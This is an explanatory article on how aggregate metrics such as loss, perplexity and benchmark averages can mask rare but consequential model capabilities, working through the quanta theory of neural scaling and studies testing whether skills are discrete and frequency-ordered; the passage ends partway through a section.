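# Why aggregate loss and benchmark averages can hide rare critical capabilities

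## What do loss and benchmark averages measure, and what can they hide?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. People who follow the field usually summarize a model's ability with one of three numbers: its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text; its average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions; or a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. All three are aggregate metrics, meaning that each pools performance over many different inputs. A model can gain an ability that matters for only a small share of those inputs without changing the number much, and some of these abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, may have large consequences.

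### Loss and perplexity

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for lay readers, describes the usual way to choose them. The developer starts with a vocabulary of single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of adjacent items as a new item, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into pieces.

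Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Wei, in *Intuitions on language models*, a set of lecture slides from OpenAI, uses the example "The capital of Azerbaijan is", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "Baku". The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 1 costs nothing and a small probability costs a lot. The loss is the average penalty over all *n* tokens of a text, a quantity also known as cross-entropy:

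L = −(1/n) Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position *t*. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their mean, 1.03. Three quarters of the total comes from the one token that the model got badly wrong. In a text of ten thousand tokens the same mistake would add 0.0002 to the loss.

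Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.8, and carries the same information on another scale. *Dive into Deep Learning (2021)*, a textbook, explains that perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor, equal to the vocabulary size for a model that guesses evenly among all tokens, and infinite for a model that gives the true tokens zero probability.

Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower the loss on a huge collection of text. Using more computation to train larger models on more text lowers the loss further, and the improvement is regular enough to describe with a scaling law. This is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above some floor by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the computation removes about 11% of that part. Wei's slides reproduce a 2020 plot by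 Jared Kaplan and colleagues in which the pattern holds over seven orders of magnitude of computation.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Post-training then shapes how the model acts, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of Anthropic, says that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Pretraining loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

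### Benchmark averages and capability indices

A benchmark average is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. For years the standard example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 (random guessing would score 25%), GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores then stopped rising, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. If the 57 subjects had equal weight, a model could answer every question in one of them wrong and lose less than two percentage points.

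Since each benchmark stops being useful in this way, researchers have looked for a scale that lasts longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* presents a statistical method that combines results from many tests to score models from different years on one scale, even if they were never given the same test. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 137 on it (90% interval 133 to 138), and o1, released three months later, scores 143 (141 to 144).

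### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful. Loss is easy to measure because it needs only text the model has not seen, and no one has to write questions or grade answers. It is also precise, because every token in the test text contributes a measurement. A developer who keeps the same test text can also compare models across many years, which no single benchmark has allowed for long.

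In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Such a clear change of pace would be hard to see in a series of benchmarks that each saturate after a few years.

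Perplexity scores are harder to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scores depend on how text is cut into tokens and on the training data. Even scores within OpenAI's own series may not be comparable, since the company changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

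### Two sets of weights

Predicting text takes many different skills, and Wei's slides write a model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of them: a thousandth times its accuracy at grammar, plus a thousandth times its knowledge of the world, plus a ten-thousandth times its mathematics, plus a millionth times its spatial reasoning, and so on down a very long list. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But the form is right for any average, and in general terms it reads:

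M = Σ wₛ cₛ

Here *M* is the aggregate metric, cₛ is the model's competence at skill *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, and wₛ is the share of the text or test that calls for that skill. (For loss, where lower is better, cₛ stands for the penalty that the model avoids on the tokens where the skill helps.) The consequences of the model's abilities need a second sum:

R = Σ vₛ cₛ

where vₛ is how much the skill matters in the world. Nobody can measure vₛ exactly, and a bank and a hospital would set it differently. The sum is also a simplification, because some consequences need two skills at once. It is enough to show where the trouble comes from, which is that the composition of a text or a test fixes the *w*'s and has no particular reason to match the *v*'s.

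*M* is a good guide to *R* under either of two conditions. If their weights agree, *R* is just *M* on another scale. If the weights differ but all skills improve in step, *M* still works because any one skill can stand in for the rest. It isn't enough for every skill to improve. If most improve slightly and one improves sharply, *M* and *R* both rise, but a small rise in *M* comes with a large rise in *R*.

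In an example with invented numbers, a model has three skills. Everyday prose makes up 90% of the test text, school arithmetic 9.99%, and finding exploitable flaws in software 0.01%. If the skills were weighted by their consequences instead, the weights would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Model B is the same as model A except that it has become good at finding flaws, while model C is the same as A except that it writes slightly better prose.

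| | Prose | Arithmetic | Finding flaws | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in M (w) | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | | |
| Weight in R (v) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | | |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.7799 | 0.180 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.7800 | 0.860 |
| Model C | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.7979 | 0.182 |

B's consequences are almost five times as large as A's, but its average is only 0.000085 higher. C's average exceeds A's by about 200 times that amount, though its consequences are almost the same as A's. Ranking the three by *M* would put C well ahead and treat A and B as equal.

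They would also have good statistical reasons for doing so. On a test of 10,000 questions, a score near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.004, roughly fifty times the difference between A and B, and only about one question would require the skill that changed. Comparing the two models question by question might reveal that one answer, but that comparison no longer uses the average.

Real models show the same dilution. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding? (2024)* compared models built for very long documents with LLaMA2, an older Meta model that could take in only 4,096 tokens at a time. LLaMA2 had a comparable perplexity on long text even though it could not handle long context, because perplexity there mostly reflected how well a model used nearby words. In the terms above, the use of distant information had a small *w*, even though it might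 matter a lot to someone checking a long contract.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about copying strings of zeros and ones, which holds for a wide class of models with the standard architecture. If a model copies some string correctly and confidently at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its loss on them comes arbitrarily close to its loss on the correct one. The experiments compared a string of zeros with the same string with a one at the end. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the second one correctly collapsed and the two losses converged, both in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. One wrong digit among thousands barely changes the average loss, but it would make a password or an account number useless.

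There is some evidence that competences often rise together. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* predicts the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from each model's release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, so the release date added information that loss did not capture. The fit is close, but loss and the index are both aggregates, so a skill with almost no weight in either could have improved or declined sharply without noticeably affecting it.

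### Critical abilities, and three ways of being rare

A critical capability is an ability whose presence has large consequences. In the formula, it is a skill with a large *v* and any *w*. Many critical abilities are common. Writing software, for example, has large economic effects and also fills much of the training text and many of the benchmarks, so averages almost certainly reflect it. Loss and some critical abilities also move together in OpenAI's figures. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that big advances in computer security and mathematics came with models whose loss was below 0.8, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. Averages can hide a critical ability only when it is also rare, and "rare" can mean three things that call for different remedies.

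An ability is **rare in the output** if it succeeds in only a small share of attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries, it has about a 90% chance of failing all of the first hundred, and an evaluator may well record a zero. But an attacker who can check the results automatically and try ten thousand times should expect about ten successes. Evaluators can address this by making more attempts or by improving elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out what a model can already do.

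More attempts don't help when an ability is **rare in the test**, meaning that few or no questions require it. If its *w* is zero, the benchmark average is the same whether or not the model has the ability. To detect it, someone has to think of the ability and write new questions, which can be hard to do in advance. KIberblick reports that Pachocki expects further field-changing abilities once OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but that he doesn't know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today.

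A skill is **rare in the data** if it helps to predict only a tiny share of the training text. Such a skill can still be common in tests. Competition mathematics, for example, makes up little of the web but a good part of the best-known benchmarks. Average loss can hide a skill that is rare in the data, and the remedy is to measure loss separately on text where the skill is common. If one token in ten required finding software flaws, instead of one in ten thousand, the step from model A to model B would raise the average by 0.085, which would be easy to notice. Rarity in the data may also affect when a model learns a skill. On one theory, a model's performance consists of many separate skills, called quanta, which it learns roughly in order of how often each one helps.

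## How can a smooth loss curve be the sum of many sudden gains?

Language models' loss falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers add training text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But particular abilities sometimes show emergence, meaning that they are near zero in every model below a certain size and clearly present above it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for both. It proposes that a model acquires its skills one by one, each suddenly, but that there are so many skills that the average over all of them looks smooth. A city's demand for electricity looks smooth for the same reason, even though each lamp is either on or off.

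### The assumptions

The theory assumes that predicting text breaks down into a countable list of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out a step of arithmetic. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has. The name comes from Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy is divided into discrete packets. It is unrelated to "quantization", which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision.

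Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns them in order, starting with those that lower it most. The only effect of adding parameters or training text is that the model learns more quanta in that order.

A quantum's use frequency is the share of tokens on which it improves prediction. The theory also assumes that use frequencies fall along the list as a power law. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law. The second most common word appears very roughly half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on.

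### From separate skills to a power law

Let pₖ be the use frequency of the *k*-th quantum on the list. The power law is

pₖ = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where *a* is a positive number that sets how steeply the frequencies fall. The constant ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all *k*, and dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to 1. They have to add up to 1 because the derivation assumes that each token depends on just one quantum.

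Suppose that a model pays a penalty *H* on a token if it lacks the relevant quantum and a smaller penalty *F* if it has it, and that *H* and *F* are the same for every quantum. A model with the first *n* quanta then has the loss

Lₙ = F + (H − F) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of the text that calls for a skill the model still lacks. Approximating it with an integral gives

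Lₙ ≈ F + (H − F) × n^−a / (a ζ(a+1))

Here *F* is the floor on the loss, and *H* − *F* is the reducible loss, the most that learning could remove. As the model learns more quanta, the remaining reducible loss follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to n^−a, even though each individual gain is sudden.

Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case with unequal penalties. Because rare tokens tend to be harder to guess, they set the penalty for lacking a quantum to −ln pₖ, which is larger for rarer quanta. The loss still follows a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

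A developer can't set *n* directly, but can control the number of parameters and the amount of data. If every quantum takes up the same number *C* of parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for *N*/*C* quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^−a. For data, the theory assumes that a model must see τ examples of a quantum before learning it. A text of *D* tokens contains about D × pₖ examples of the *k*-th quantum, so the model learns quanta up to the one where D × pₙ = τ. Since pₙ is proportional to n^−(a+1), *n* grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^−(a/(a+1)). The exponent for data is a little smaller than the exponent for parameters because each new quantum takes up the same number of parameters but is rarer than the last, so it takes more text to learn.

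*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain why some model architectures scale better than others. It combines the data and parameter limits in one rule, in which a model learns only the skills that are common enough in its data, starting with the most frequent, until it runs out of parameters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a joint law of this kind to twenty combinations of model size and amount of data. It fitted better than the standard formula, which adds a term for parameters to a term for data, but a version with a more gradual transition between the limits fitted better still.

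Parts of the theory appeared earlier in Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which analysed a very simple learner, a lookup table that memorizes the right answer for every item it sees and fails only on new items. If item *i* turns up with probability θᵢ, the chance of an error after *D* examples is the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^D over all items, because an item causes an error only if it is absent from all *D* examples and then turns up. If the item frequencies follow a power law with exponent a+1, this error falls as D^−(a/(a+1)), the same exponent as above. Most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency near 1/*D*, which the learner is only just beginning to see. Hutter also found that the learning curve of a single run gets noisier, relative to its height, as the data grow. The quanta theory predicts less of this noise because it assumes that learning a skill takes many examples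 instead of one.

Michaud and colleagues say they were also strongly influenced by Neel Nanda's 2022 conjecture that phase changes are everywhere in large models. A phase change is a sudden improvement at one skill during training. If he is right, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small phase changes. In one of Nanda's examples, a small model learned to add five-digit numbers, and the loss on each digit of the answer had its own sudden drop.

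### A worked example

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for a family of real language models. With *a* = 0.083, the constant ζ(1.083) is about 12.63, so the most useful quantum helps on one token in 12.6. For the millionth quantum, k^(a+1) is 3.15 million, so it helps on one token in 12.63 × 3.15 million, or 39.8 million. The table also shows how much text a model would need to meet each quantum 1,000 times, an illustrative value of τ.

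| Quantum | Helps on one token in | Text with 1,000 examples | Reducible loss left once the model has learned this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.6 | 12,600 tokens | 92% |
| 1,000th | 22,400 | 22 million tokens | 54% |
| 1,000,000th | 39.8 million | 40 billion tokens | 30% |
| 1,000,000,000th | 70.5 billion | 71 trillion tokens | 17% |

Suppose a model has learned the first million quanta and a developer trains a successor that learns a million more. The successor needs about 84 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. The reducible loss falls from 30.3% of its original size to 28.6%, so a million new skills have removed only 1.7% of the original reducible loss.

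Suppose the millionth quantum is a critical capability. Learning it removes one part in 39.8 million of the reducible loss. The effect is still tiny if lacking the skill carries a large penalty on the tokens that need it. With the frequency-dependent penalty, −ln pₖ, the penalty is 17.5 on each such token, and learning the skill lowers the average loss by 0.00000044. At the recent pace that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models, the loss falls by that much every minute and a half.

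The loss does carry some information about such a skill. If the theory held exactly, the loss would determine *n*, and *n* would determine which skills the model had. If *n* were a million, measuring the loss to within a thousandth of its reducible part would determine *n* to within about 40,000. Anyone with the list of quanta in order could then look up whether a model probably had a given skill, but nobody has that list.

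The theory implies that a rare skill would be hard to predict by testing smaller models. It would appear after more common skills, and smaller models would lack it entirely rather than have a weak version of it. They would score zero whether the skill was one model generation away or five.

### A task built to fit the theory

Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism works when the data have the right structure. They created a task whose input is a string of 0s and 1s. Exactly one of the first 500 positions holds a 1, and its place identifies which of 500 subtasks the network has to do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the remaining 100, and the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s in those three positions is odd or even. Computer scientists call this a sparse parity problem. Knowing the three positions for one subtask doesn't help the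 network find those for another, so each subtask is a separate skill. The researchers set *a* to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about a third of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

They then trained small neural networks on the task, varying the number of neurons from 10 to 500 and the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. On any one subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped steeply. The drops came at different times, and the mean loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. Networks of different sizes showed a similar pattern, with some noise. Each subtask had a rough size threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, and the threshold tended to be lower for more common subtasks.

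Sudden gains can therefore add up to a power law. The experiment can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built both the separate skills and the power law of frequencies into the data.

Even on purpose-built data, the loss fell faster than the theory predicts. It should have followed a power law in the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected. A subtask a thousand times rarer than another should take a thousand times as long to learn, but the measured relation implies only about 270 times as long. If language models behaved similarly, a forecast based on frequency alone would predict that rare skills appear later than they do.

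The exponents for parameters and data also differed from the predicted values for some choices of *a*. For data, the researchers suspected the cause was that they had stopped each run when the mean loss was lowest, since the networks would have learned more subtasks after that point. When they counted those too, the number of subtasks learned grew with the data roughly as predicted.

### Tests on language models

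For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. They ran seven of the models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text from outside the training set and recorded the loss on every token. For the six smaller models, the mean loss followed a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, compared with the 0.076 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. The largest model didn't fit the power law, and they left it out when they measured the exponent.

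Almost any value of *a* would have been compatible with the theory, so the test is whether other quantities agree with 0.083. For example, that value implies that loss falls during training with an exponent of about 0.077, but the measured exponents for the Pythia models were between 0.037 and 0.06. Michaud and colleagues also looked at parameter and data exponents from a range of earlier studies, and judged them too messy to support or contradict the predicted relation between the two.

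Losses on single tokens give a more direct view. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the other losses were spread over a wide range. If each token depended on one quantum, and every quantum lowered the loss by the same amount, the losses would instead have formed two clusters, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest. The near-zero losses added almost nothing to the mean, most of which came from tokens to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

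The researchers then tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens, the loss fell abruptly at one size. They call these tokens monogenic, after traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene, because in their theory predicting such a token depends on a single quantum. But on most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. They call these polygenic, and suppose that several quanta, learned at different scales, each improve the prediction a little.

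This reconciles the theory with the observation that most tokens improve gradually, but a smooth curve on one token could come from several jumps or from none, and the curve alone doesn't show which. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The abrupt cases are also uncertain, because there was only one model of each size. Training several of each size from different random starting points would show whether a sudden drop was a real threshold or a lucky run.

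In the most ambitious test, the researchers tried to find the quanta and count how often a model uses them. A token's gradient lists how a slight change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss on that token. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, excluded those it could have copied from earlier in the text, and used a clustering algorithm to group the rest by how similar their gradients were.

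Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, so the shared skill seemed to be counting upward. More often, a cluster consisted of one token that appeared for the same reason each time. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster was the word "time" after "Once upon a".

The cluster sizes are a rough estimate of the use frequencies. Sorted from largest to smallest, they should follow a power law with a slope of −(a+1) = −1.083 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible, but they describe the agreement as very rough.

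This support is weaker than it may sound. An uncertainty of 0.2 around the slope of −1.24 allows any *a* between 0.04 and 0.44, and the consequences vary a lot across that range. With *a* = 0.24, which matches the measured slope, the first million quanta would leave about 3% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% in the worked example. On the parity task, where the right slope was known to be −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, an error of 0.3 even though the skills really were separate.

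In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated how the frequencies of some 65,000 scholarly concepts fall off in OpenAlex, a database of academic works. They got an exponent of 1.23 or 1.24, depending on the method, and call the match with the Pythia clusters strikingly close. The match looks like independent confirmation, but it may well be a coincidence, given the error in the cluster measurement. Their own exponent also varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

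In a short talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) said it was complicated whether this account describes language modelling. That seems a fair reading of the Pythia results, which are compatible with the theory but would also be compatible with quite different ones. Later work has tested more closely whether skills are discrete and whether models learn them in order of frequency.

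### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

If the theory is roughly right, it could be used to forecast the amount of data, model size and loss at which a capability will appear, before any model has shown a trace of it. A loss curve alone can't do this. Michaud and colleagues suggest making the forecast by estimating how often the capability would help to predict the training text. Suppose that a skill would help on one token in a billion. With a threshold of 1,000 examples, a model needs about a trillion tokens to learn it. Solving the frequency formula for *k*, with *a* = 0.083, puts the skill at about number 20 million on the list, so the model must have room for 20 million quanta. When the model learns this skill, it will have about 24% of its reducible loss left.

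The theory also gives some idea of how an ability would arrive. An ability that rests on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list, should appear suddenly. If its quanta are far apart, it should improve gradually as models grow. (Abilities that work only when several skills are all in place are a further complication.)

Forecasts of this general kind can work if the frequency is known. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) controlled it in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text in different proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb once they made up more than 30%. Larger models had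 lower thresholds for the same biographies, and the threshold followed a power law in model size, which made it predictable. The researchers confirmed this relation on real facts from Wikipedia, and found similar thresholds for a simple reasoning skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

One result from Gu and colleagues complicates the worked example. With the biographies at 20% of the text, they trained the 70-million-parameter model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. They explain that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its loss most by using that capacity on web text, so storing the biographies becomes worthwhile only if they are common enough or the model is large enough. A thousand examples of a skill may therefore be necessary, but they are enough only if the model has spare capacity. They also warn that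 testing small models on a small domain may give little or no indication of how larger ones will do.

Smith and colleagues could not control the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic to estimate how often it appeared there. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and had software check whether the references were real. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of the number of parameters and the number of works on the topic. These two quantities accounted for 60% of the variation, and for 74% to 94% within single families of models. The forecast is useful but coarse, because it predicts the average quality of recall on a topic but not when a model will learn a particular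 fact.

People can count biographies and references in a text, but for most critical capabilities they can't easily count the places where the capability helps. For an ability such as finding exploitable flaws in software, someone would have to identify the tokens it would help predict. Searching for texts about software flaws isn't enough, because many sentences about a flaw are easy to predict without any ability to find one, and the ability might help with code that never mentions flaws. Experts could mark the relevant tokens in a random sample of text by hand, but if the ability helped on one token in 40 million, they would have to read about 400 million tokens to find ten examples.

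The clustering method doesn't solve this problem, because it works only on skills that a model already has. Michaud and colleagues deliberately chose tokens that their model predicted well, since the method can't detect machinery that the model lacks. Clustering a larger model could reveal skills that a smaller one lacks, and researchers could then estimate when the smaller one would have learned them. But this wouldn't reveal skills that no model has yet.

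It is also unclear whether the skills people care about correspond to quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and that the quanta they find often don't match any skill a person could name. "Finding software flaws" may be hundreds of quanta, scattered along the list and mostly useful for other things too.

Even a good estimate of the frequency would leave the other numbers uncertain. The threshold of 1,000 examples is an assumption, and it may well differ between skills. If the real number for some skill were 100 or 10,000, the forecast would be off by a factor of ten. We also don't know how much space a quantum takes up, so we can't convert its place on the list into a number of parameters. Finally, the calculation applies only to pretraining. If a model learns to find software flaws mainly through reinforcement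 learning, how often the skill helps to predict web text may have little effect on when the skill appears.

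## Are skills really discrete and learned in order of frequency?

A forecast based on a skill's frequency in the training text relies on three assumptions of the quanta theory: models acquire each skill all at once (discreteness), learning one skill does not make another easier or harder (independence), and the most often useful skills come first (frequency order). Researchers have tested all three, mostly on small models and artificial tasks. Discreteness has some support, though it is hard to tell apart from gradual learning. Independence fails in several experiments, and where it fails, frequency alone does not determine the order of learning.

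### Looking for sudden gains inside a smooth curve

On most tokens, the loss falls gradually, and Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether such a curve was truly smooth or the sum of several sudden gains. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method for breaking these curves into their components.

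A model's parameters can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training moves the point, and a direction in this space is a particular combination of parameter changes. Suppose that a model learns to add digits by moving in one direction and learns to carry a 1 by moving in another. The loss on a token that needs both skills will fall twice, and the two falls may blur together. POLCA gives each direction its own curve, in four steps:

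1. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the slope of the average loss changes fastest, leaving out directions they have already chosen. (This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) They later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since it probably reflects oscillation.
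2. For each token *x* and direction *b*, they estimate how much of the change in loss between two saved copies of the model came from movement along *b*. This is roughly the slope of the token's loss along *b* times the distance moved along *b*, or ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩, where θₜ stands for the parameters at time *t*. A second term corrects for curvature.
3. They add up these changes over time, which gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction.
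4. Within each direction, a clustering algorithm groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so it can depend on several skills.

The first test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The researchers knew which digits of each answer required a carried 1, so they could check whether clustering grouped those digits together. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions well but did not isolate carrying; 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, and that group contained about three quarters of all the carries that the algorithm had assigned to a group.

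Kangaslahti and colleagues also looked for hidden breakthroughs, which they define as groups whose curves bend most sharply, on average, after the overall loss has levelled off. 35.5% of the POLCA groups met this definition, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

The comparison with ordinary loss curves favored POLCA, which could pick its best group from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary curves provided only one set of groups. Randomly chosen directions also produced a group that was 90% carries, so much of the improvement comes from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. The choice of directions mattered more for hidden breakthroughs, which appeared in only 3.1% of the groups from random directions. But every curve has a point where it bends most, even if the bend is gentle, so the 35.5% figure measures how often a group's main change came late, not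 whether that change was sudden.

In the second test, a model with 40 million parameters learned from Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along the direction dropped abruptly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, so averaging would partly cancel the two changes.

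Both models are tiny by current standards, and the method needs frequently saved copies of the model and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. It also can't yet find rare skills. The smallest group the algorithm could report had 150 of the 5,000 tokens in the arithmetic test and 300 of the 12,600 in the Wikipedia test, so it would have missed a skill used on one token in a thousand. A larger sample of text could lower that limit, but the sample would have to be enormous to find a skill used on one token in 40 million.

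Artificial tasks show more clearly how a gradual curve can hide separate steps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks of the kind Michaud and colleagues used. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

They then built tasks from two parts, a parity specific to the task and a parity shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time. The rest of the time both answers are equally likely, so the average uncertainty is half a bit. The loss on one task levelled off at almost exactly half a bit, then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared parity. With many parts instead of two, the loss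 would fall in steps small enough to look like a smooth decline.

A model may gain a skill suddenly without having a separate set of components for it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to move individual skills from large general models into small specialized ones by removing the components that a skill did not need. They found that skills are often not confined to one set of components. This doesn't rule out discrete learning, but it makes a quantum harder to identify by looking for its components.

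### Explanations without a list of skills

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed the main smooth alternative, in which larger models approximate a single function more finely. Suppose the inputs lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, and a network with *N* parameters divides it into about *N* regions and fits a linear approximation in each. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error within a region is proportional to the square of its width, and the loss to the square of the error, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−4/d).

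This produces a power law without any discrete skills. The exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured would correspond to a surface with about 48 dimensions. But some value of *d* will match almost any exponent, just as some value of *a* will in the quanta theory, so the exponent can't show which account is right. Under the quanta theory, a model slightly too small to learn a rare skill lacks it completely, whereas in the simplest version of the smooth account, that model has a slightly worse version of the skill than a larger model does.

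*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) offers a more abrupt alternative, describing training as a series of jumps between whole algorithms. For example, a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face first memorizes the examples and later finds a method that works for all of them. A barrier may separate the two, because small changes to the memorizing network only make it worse. Gokhale assumes, by analogy with chemical reactions, that the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. On this view, learning replaces one way of answering many questions with another, whereas in the quanta theory it adds one skill at a time. The framework rests on a conjecture about networks' internal algorithms and simplified assumptions about how those algorithms change, so it is more a proposal than a tested rival.

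The evidence that skills are discrete is strongest for small, sharply defined computations such as parity and carrying. Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear how far this applies to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Most critical capabilities are probably complex skills.

### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

If something stable determines the order in which models learn skills, different models should learn them in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this with 91 tasks that have short, unambiguous answers. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested copies of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, saved about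 every 20 billion tokens through at most the first trillion tokens of training. They recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task.

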